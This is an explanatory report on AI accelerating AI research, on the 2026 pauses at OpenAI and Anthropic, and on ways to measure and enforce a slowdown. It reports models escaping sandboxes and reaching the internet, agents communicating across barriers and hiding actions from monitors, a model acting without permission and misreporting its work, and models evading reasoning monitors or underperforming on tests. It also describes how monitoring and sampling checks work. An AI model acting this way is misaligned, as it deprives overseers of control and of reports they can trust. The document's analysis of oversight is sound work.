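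The formula shows only that the two figures could both be right. Staff might be exaggerating, or they might really be much faster and now be waiting for chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what an earlier fourfold claim would mean if it applied to everything employees do. Anthropic would have to be as well off as if it had no AI but all its technical staff got four hours of work done for every hour they worked, including meetings and thinking. The author thinks this is very unlikely.

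Estimates from other surveys are smaller. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Someone who would give up 40% of the team thinks 60 people with agents are as good as 100 without them, so the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.67. This is still an opinion, but a question about giving up colleagues is harder to answer carelessly.

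The amount of code produced is a third kind of evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic models, this implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa 2026). He assumes that AI-written code is as good and as concise as the earlier code, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. He alone takes responsibility for the note, and others at METR disagree with him.

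### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Every few months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that examines whether AI could automate research fast enough to be dangerous. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. The supporting staff survey was too small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

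Anthropic addressed that possibility in its August report, using a factor of two as the test. It wrote that its research was significantly faster with AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again rated the risk as low, but with less confidence, because its models now did so well on its best task-based tests that the tests were no longer informative.

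METR also read a private version of Anthropic's report, which was less certain in its wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that telling the public "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

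In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the November assessment together with Anthropic's safety policy, went further and wrote that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

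No measurement this rough can settle whether a quantity is just above or just below two. The answer also depends on what the factor compares. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August test as a comparison with the same research done without AI. METR's doubling is a comparison with Anthropic's own past. Converting one to the other takes two corrections, which pull in opposite directions:

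1. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the earlier rate.
2. Anthropic already had some help from AI in that earlier period. If that help made research 1.1 times as fast, the present pace is 1.8 × 1.1, or 1.98 times what it would be without AI.

Assuming 1.2 in the second step would put the company over the threshold at 2.16, while assuming no help at all would leave it under at 1.8. So people can agree on every score METR saw and still disagree about whether the company crossed the threshold. A threshold meant to give early warning should probably count as crossed when the evidence is inconclusive, since its purpose is to prompt action before the danger is certain.

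Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but stood by them. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including how it measured up to its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement.

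In September the company had not found a sustained doubling, and the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 that month put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The unreleased models that METR counted six weeks later explain at least some of the difference.

### What the companies count

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude "leads". In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that the share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide who had led it. The definition of "leads" matters at least as much as the number, because a model can lead a project even when people choose the question, set the budget and make the final judgement. The share also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. By the partial-automation formula, research would go 1.35 times as fast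 if Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but compute had grown substantially too, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this makes it hard to isolate the agents' effect.

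OpenAI's 18 November update, *Research acceleration*, is more useful because it counts tasks that agents completed without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents' working time rose elevenfold, to the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Agents did far better at some kinds of work than others.

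| Kind of research work | Tasks agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

Agents take over monitoring and answering questions while people still do much of the building, which is the pattern that limits overall progress in the partial-automation formula. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. Most of the ideas also came from people. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but some pretraining staff had developed ideas together with an agent,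 and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

### A frontier that rises at a steady rate

So far, the best scores in the field are not climbing faster than before, which they should be if AI were doubling the pace of research everywhere. On Epoch's index, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version, it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about a sixth faster, while the company's researchers sharply increased their use of agents.

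This result differs from METR's largely because Epoch follows the best model from any company, while METR followed one company's models, some of which Epoch could not test. A company's models can also improve faster than the frontier while the company is catching up. Suppose the frontier rises 15 points a year and a company that starts 5 points behind catches up within the year. Its models gain 20 points, a third more than the frontier, though the field hasn't accelerated. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up.

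Some of the disagreement is about data, however, and should be resolved over time. A company at the frontier is no longer catching up, so if Anthropic keeps its new pace after getting there, the public frontier should rise faster as it releases newer models. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 or 15 points a year, either Anthropic was catching up or it held back its best models.

Naam's larger complaint is that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He compares them with data on the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to agents. He estimates that the agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Converting index scores into METR's task lengths would suggest almost nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times as long. He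 also finds that OpenAI's figure for real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

Part of the gap arises because the two sides define a task's length differently. METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the remaining factor of about three at OpenAI to the tidiness of tasks that a program can grade. His point about the level of ability is well supported, and it is a serious objection to the claim that AI can already do a week of research unaided.

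Naam's point about growth is weaker. OpenAI warns that staff may change what they ask of agents as the agents improve. If they hand over harder work, the success rate will understate the agents' progress. In the same data, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could do at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Research also doesn't always need an 80% success rate. If a researcher can easily recognise a correct result, four independent attempts at a 46% success rate will produce at least one about 91% of the time. Where checking takes a lot of work, as it often does with research code, Naam's 80% standard is better.

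METR's separate tests of public models do not settle the question. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research needs are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

### What forecasts of full automation assume

Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data. He concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings gives less than a year until AI can build its successors alone.

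Such dates depend heavily on the curve a forecaster chooses. The two published figures for the share of research led by Claude, taken as 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, fit many curves. A straight line through them rises about four percentage points a month. An S-curve, the usual shape for the spread of a new technology, rises slowly at first, then faster, and flattens near the top.

| Curve through the same two points | Claude leads half | Claude leads 95% |
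|---|---|---|
| Straight line | About February 2027 | About the end of 2027 |
| S-curve | October 2026 | About March 2027 |

Both curves are based on the assumption that the last tasks will be no harder than the rest, but OpenAI's success rates suggest that some will be harder. Two data points also aren't enough to tell whether the trend is already changing.

Forecasts based on task lengths also assume that progress on benchmarks carries over to real work. Naam's 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real ability grows as fast as benchmark performance and doubles every four months, the gap delays a forecast by about 20 months. That is a long delay for a forecast of 2027, but the predicted abilities would still arrive. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam believes, no fixed delay will correct the forecast. This is the most important factual dispute about the forecasts, and OpenAI's monthly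 figures could largely settle it if the company holds the mix of tasks constant.

The trend in METR's benchmark is more reliable than the task lengths measured on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data using different treatments of uncertain human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift a forecast by about five months if they double every four months. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Forecasters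 who fitted their trend to progress below 30 minutes may have expected too much progress beyond it.

All these forecasts also assume that AI will learn the kinds of judgement researchers still think they are better at, such as choosing which ideas deserve an experiment. One of the OpenAI pretraining researchers believed they were still better than the agents at this, but was not at all confident that it would last.

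## What companies have paused, and what extra time buys

Amodei says the question about any slowdown was always "what would you do with the extra time?", and he thinks there was no good answer in 2023. That year's models couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models do cheat and break into computers, so researchers can observe the faults they want to prevent and test whether a remedy works. According to the Indian Express, he would use the time to run companies better ("operational excellence") and to work on alignment, testing and interpretability (the science of what happens inside a model). He also wants the public to have time to decide how society should use AI.

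This answer only works if there is enough time, and Amodei asked for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks the work needs many years, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous plans" to have AI speed it up. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doesn't think a slower pace would help at all. In September he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when the driver needed to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

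OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their work more than once in 2026. These slowdowns were all much shorter than a year, but they give some idea of what a company can do with a few weeks.

| Slowdown in 2026 | What stopped | What carried on | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release; its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
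| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations; higher-risk reinforcement learning | Lower-risk training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Security tests by teams of agents | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Work on later models | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model; general release of some new models | Small-scale research; updates to existing models | At least six weeks, until January |

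### OpenAI's August pause

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on the largest run. The company cited the incident and early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* described the pause as covering "much of its model development". Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

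OpenAI spent the time mostly on containment and monitoring. It required stronger sandboxes, cut riskier work off from the internet and removed shared services that an attacker might exploit, such as the one that had let the July agents find each other. It moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, while many Astra workloads waited.

The new monitoring uses detectors to inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and any reasoning it has written. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

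OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers. With a fixed number of chips, work that used to take 100 hours would take 120, so the company would get a sixth less of it done. After twelve weeks it would have lost two weeks of that work, as much as it lost in the pause. The actual overhead varies widely between workloads, but a permanent safeguard can evidently slow research more than a short pause does.

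OpenAI wanted evidence from the smaller runs that its models behaved and its safeguards worked before it started the largest run. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

### The September pause and the shelved model

The new safeguards faced a serious test on 20 September, when a configuration error let a research model in training reach a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the run went on for about two and a half hours. The detectors worked as intended, but staff responded more slowly than the August rule would allow if it covered this alert. OpenAI had announced network controls meant to prevent a single weakness from giving a model internet access, but it had only started putting them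 in place.

OpenAI then paused frontier model training for 11 days. It used teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments, and they found unknown flaws in open-source software, as well as services that staff had misconfigured. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's admission that these weaknesses let agents escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The agents also found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. But OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the weaknesses, tightened network access and resumed training on 1 October.

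Other organisations benefited too. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses, and it could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

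This is the clearest evidence that a company can use a short pause well, but also that two weeks in August were not enough to secure the same research environment. The repairs may still be incomplete. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

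OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that escaped in September, because of its behaviour. In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a choice between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority.

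OpenAI gave up a release that was only weeks away, which is better evidence of sincerity than delaying distant research. The sacrifice was limited because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In some tests, GPT-6.2 was better than GPT-6 at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This problem differs from the ones that held back GPT-6.1, but it does not suggest that a few extra weeks had made the models easier to control.

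### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first delayed a release in the summer of 2022, when it had finished training its first Claude model. Amodei chose to do more safety testing instead of releasing it because he did not want to set off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* quotes Amodei as saying he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Anthropic got more time to test its model, but the rest of the field slowed down little, if at all.

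In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards. The policy briefly delayed the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, after safety staff warned that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic tested it for almost a week, decided that it was weaker than they had feared, and released it. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarised reporting by Bloomberg, Amodei found the decision to delay "painful", partly because rivals were about to release models of their own. He was also closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion.

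Another promise in the policy that did not last was to define each level of safeguards before Anthropic's models reached the level below, including the tests that would show when a model was getting close. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level without having published the tests for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy did say which abilities would require the fourth level.

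Anthropic's rewritten safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the old rule, the decision to pause depended on how dangerous the model was and whether the safeguards were adequate. It now also depends on how close the competition is, which weakens the promise most in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

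A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gave an argument that would justify such a change. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. If Anthropic stops alone and a rival takes its place, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points. The figures are illustrative, and the argument is strongest against an open-ended stop. A company with a lead of a few months can pause for a few weeks and still be ahead, so it could have kept a promise of short pauses.

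### Anthropic's delays in 2026

Anthropic slowed down in several ways after dropping the pledge. It kept its Mythos model from the public from February to June, though Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group still got access on the day Anthropic announced the model in April. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during tests.

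The November delay, by contrast, did not follow any incident, according to Amodei. Anthropic wants to improve alignment and the protection of the next model's weights before pretraining starts, and it will wait beyond January if the work isn't ready. Delaying at this stage makes sense for security because the weights don't exist yet and so can't be stolen. The company now requires its most sensitive models to run on special clusters with tightly restricted access. It is also reviewing its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data. Mynavi News (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved staff to safety work mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams.

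Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models while its safeguards catch up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the delays "costly" and that the company had kept releasing updates to its Mythos and Fable models.

### What a few weeks can buy

Some safety work has a definite end, such as moving a workload to a better sandbox or building a restricted cluster. A pause lets staff finish it before a more capable model arrives. They can also check the result, because an agent either escapes or doesn't. The September pause went fairly well for both reasons.

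Alignment research has no such end point. In August, OpenAI said it was extending its training to make models more honest about their actions. A month later, it shelved GPT-6.1 partly because the model misreported what it had done, and in early October one of its coding agents falsely told a user that a program's monitoring was still there. The problem therefore remained after a few weeks, though this doesn't prove that the new training failed, since much of these models' training may have come before it.

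Moving staff to safety research may gain more time than pausing a training run. If λ, the return to research effort, is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes research about 1.5 times as fast. If safety research works this way, a company that doubles its safety staff would do about a year and a half of work in a year, a gain of six months, while a six-week pause with the same staff gains six weeks. How much Anthropic's transfers help depends on how many people already did this work and on whether the transferred staff stay after January. The transfers also shrink the teams that make models more capable, which slows progress a little more.

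The same formula shows why Lifland isn't satisfied. If the problem needs ten years of work at the present rate, finishing in two would take nearly 15 times as many researchers. No company could find that many experts soon, so a plan that allows only a year or two has to rely on AI for most of the work. OpenAI expects its models to "soon drive most security work", and its agents' success in September makes that believable. Alignment is harder because the agents doing the research could have the faults they are supposed to find. METR couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it about the July transcripts, even though that task only involved reading.

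Pauses at separate companies also don't add up to one long pause for the field. OpenAI's August and September pauses came to 25 days, about 7% of the year Amodei gave as his lower figure. Anthropic's delay will last at least 42 days, but its competitors' research and much of its own will continue in the meantime. Lifland estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If he is about right, Anthropic has gained six weeks to protect one future model and hardly any time for alignment research in general.

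### Pauses that nobody outside can check

OpenAI resumed its frontier training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public had no reason to think the pause was over. News of a restart can also spread slowly after a company publishes the date. In mid-September, The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* still described OpenAI's largest run as reportedly on hold, about two weeks after the company had restarted it.

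Outsiders know even less about Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The October prospectus, which Anthropic had legal reasons to get right, partly answers this. In it, Anthropic told investors it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. It also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The exact dates and the second reason for the delay, better alignment, come from Amodei's essay.

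The filing doesn't show how much the delay slowed Anthropic down. Another LessWrong commenter asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a group of models and would now spend its compute on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. METR examined three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October, which gives this some support, since Anthropic may have had plenty of useful work for its chips. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it used such a public statement as cover for racing ahead.

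OpenAI's August pause raises the same doubt. Siegler listed other explanations people might offer, such as controlling spending before a share sale, running short of compute, or hindering competitors. He also thought the companies might simply be afraid of what they were seeing. Outsiders would struggle to tell a pause for safety from a pause to save money. Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, that it sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision in ways that aren't obvious.

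Investors don't seem to have treated the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Index funds were buying that day, so the rise is weak evidence about the delay. Anthropic's records of what its chips and staff did between November and January would be much better evidence, and an evaluator with employee-like access could read them.

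## How a slowdown could be measured and enforced

A joint slowdown needs a limit that outsiders can measure and someone with enough access to measure it. The main proposals would limit the computing power a company uses, the abilities of its models, or how soon a new model may work on its successor. OpenAI has added a fourth, a limit on how well a model predicts text. A determined company could try to evade any of them.

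### Caps on compute

A compute cap limits how much computing a company may do. The simplest version applies to a single training run, which is roughly how the Future of Life Institute later tried to make its 2023 letter measurable. Lifland's group prefers to cap the total compute a company uses for AI research and development.

A fixed limit on training compute would allow more capable models over time, because training methods improve. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the efficiency of training algorithms has recently tripled each year. At that rate, if a rule held every run to 100 units of compute, a run at the limit would achieve after one year what takes 300 units now, and after two years what takes 900. To hold models at the same level, a regulator would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year. A cap on research compute would slow the search for better methods, because researchers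 could test fewer ideas.

Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. That uncertainty matters less for a cap on all research compute, because automated researchers run on chips too. If a company may use 50,000 chips for research, every chip it gives to agents is one it can't use for experiments.

Chips are also easier to track than ideas. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a town, which makes it hard to hide. Inspectors could compare a company's purchases and rental contracts with the chips they find, then read the records of the software that assigns jobs to those chips.

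The hard part of capping research is telling it apart from a company's other work. Companies use the same chips to answer customers' questions, and a research agent's requests look much like a customer's. A company could record research as product work, or have a partner too small to be covered by the rule run its experiments. Capping safety research would slow it down too, but exempting it would give companies a reason to classify more of their work as safety research.

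### Capability thresholds

Amodei prefers thresholds, which would let a company use as many chips as it liked on work that stayed below them. He wants a qualified agency to set the levels and hasn't proposed any himself, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI.

The idea has a forerunner from 2023. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023) proposed a scheme with five steps:

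1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers hear about it and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and the developers put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

They described four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree with one another in advance to pause. A single auditor could test several companies' models, and all the companies would pause if any model failed. In the fourth version, the law would require both the tests and the pause.

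The third step separates this scheme from what happened in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, but its competitors had no duty to stop anything. The scheme would have required them to pause related work too, such as training agents for long cyber tasks. Amodei asked for something similar in spirit when he urged every company to act as if the incident had been its own.

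Enforcing a threshold requires a reliable test. Suppose a rule applies to any model that solves at least half of a 20-task test. By chance, a model with a true success rate of 60% would score below the threshold about 13% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would reach it about 24% of the time. If the company may run the test three times and report the lowest score, the stronger model's chance of scoring below the threshold rises to about 34%. With 200 tasks, the stronger model would almost never score below the threshold in a single run. But good tasks take a lot of work to build. Zero Energy, the British government's hardest cyber range, took five months to build, and a new model solved it within the year.

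A model can also do badly on a test on purpose, or behave better because it recognises the test. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of testing as they improve, and the main methods of checking alignment to get worse. Even if the model behaves honestly and the test is precise, people may still disagree about the result, as they did over whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research.

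Another drawback of capability tests is that developers often learn what a model can do only after building it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. A regulator can still block the model's use at that point, but somebody could steal the weights.

### Evaluators inside the companies

All these limits depend on records that only the company holds, such as job logs and raw test results. Amodei's embedded evaluators would read these records but would not slow development themselves. The Indian Express quotes his claim that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

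Evaluators could check a random sample of jobs instead of reading every one. Suppose a company hides 50 forbidden jobs among 100,000 and an evaluator can recognise a forbidden job on inspection. Checking 1,000 jobs at random would give about a 40% chance of finding at least one, and checking 5,000 would raise it to 92%. This works only if the evaluator draws the sample from complete records. A company could evade the check by choosing the sample itself or by running the forbidden work on a system the evaluator doesn't know about.

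Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year, with legal power to demand documents and order changes. These examiners see far more than an outside auditor who visits once a year, but they don't always get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems fast enough.

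AI evaluators have much less authority than bank examiners, who are public officials that a bank can't send away. METR works at Anthropic by agreement, and has admitted to worrying that a harsh report would make companies less willing to invite investigators. Evaluators with a legal right of access wouldn't need to worry about that, though they might still grow too friendly with the staff they work beside.

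Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. An arrangement that one company sets up for itself can show that the practice is workable, but it can't reassure competitors much unless the evaluators may report a broken promise without asking the company first.

### A wait before a new model helps build the next

A waiting period delays the use of a new model to improve later ones, so that people have time to study it first. Amodei wants the law to set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and to let an agency extend it. In Anthropic's own trial, the wait lasts 14 days from the end of training. During that time the company won't use the model for capabilities research, but staff may use it for security and safety work once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally, Mynavi News reports.

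The effect depends on how much researchers lose by working with the older model in the meantime. Suppose a company needs 120 days to produce each generation of models, and a rule adds a 75-day wait. If all progress stopped during the wait, a generation would take 195 days, and the company would produce about 1.9 generations a year where it used to produce 3.0. But work would go on with the older model. If research with it runs at a fraction q of the speed that the new model allows, then

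days per generation = 120 + 75 × (1 − q)

| Speed of research with the older model | Days per generation | Generations a year |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 195 | 1.9 |
| Half as fast | 158 | 2.3 |
| 80% as fast | 135 | 2.7 |
| 90% as fast | 128 | 2.9 |
| Just as fast | 120 | 3.0 |

The rule therefore slows development very little when each model is only slightly better at research than the last. It slows development most when a new model is much better, which is also when people most need time to examine it. Anthropic's 14 days could lengthen the same cycle to 134 days at most, or 2.7 generations a year.

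The wait also matters more as the loop speeds up. If AI cut the cycle to 30 days, a company with no wait would produce 12 generations a year. With a 75-day wait and no useful older model, it would produce 3.5. A wait that stopped work would also rule out the runaway to infinity that Ord described, because each generation would take at least 75 days. If older models kept working during the wait, it would only slow development.

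Lifland forecasts that a 60-to-90-day rule would delay full automation by only about two months, which suggests that older models would do much of the work during each wait. Two months is roughly one waiting period, whereas a total halt during each wait would add one waiting period for every generation of models.

An evaluator could check the rule fairly easily, because a company's servers can record which staff and programs use which model. The definitions would be a bigger problem, because a company could release many small updates, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last, or declare training finished while it kept improving the model. A partly trained version can also help with research before the period set by the rule begins.

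The exemption for safety work leaves another gap, because such work can also advance AI development. A new model that repairs a flawed training environment for safety reasons also produces a better training environment. Faster monitoring code and training data that the model writes during a safety project raise the same problem. An evaluator would have to judge the purpose of the work, which the logs don't record.

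Amodei said that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately working on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A trial also lets the company find out where its definitions fail before anyone writes them into law.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On 22 November Pachocki proposed measuring a model's progress differently, using common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would have to reach a milestone before crossing a limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

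Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The evaluator notes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the correct tokens in a three-token passage. Their product is 0.1, so the log-perplexity is about 0.77 and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.15 equally likely tokens. Better predictions lower both numbers.

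Perplexity can't be lower than 1, since that would require a probability above 100%. News reports that give OpenAI's "perplexity" as 0.99 or 0.8 are therefore quoting log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. The Brazilian magazine Exame made this clear in *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Pachocki doesn't state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, as is usual in machine learning, his figures convert as follows.

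| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

With base 2, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be about 2.0 and the last row's about 1.6, but the order would be the same. The percentages are geometric averages. The range in the last row is extrapolated from recent progress and isn't the limit he proposes. He hasn't given a value or a date for that limit.

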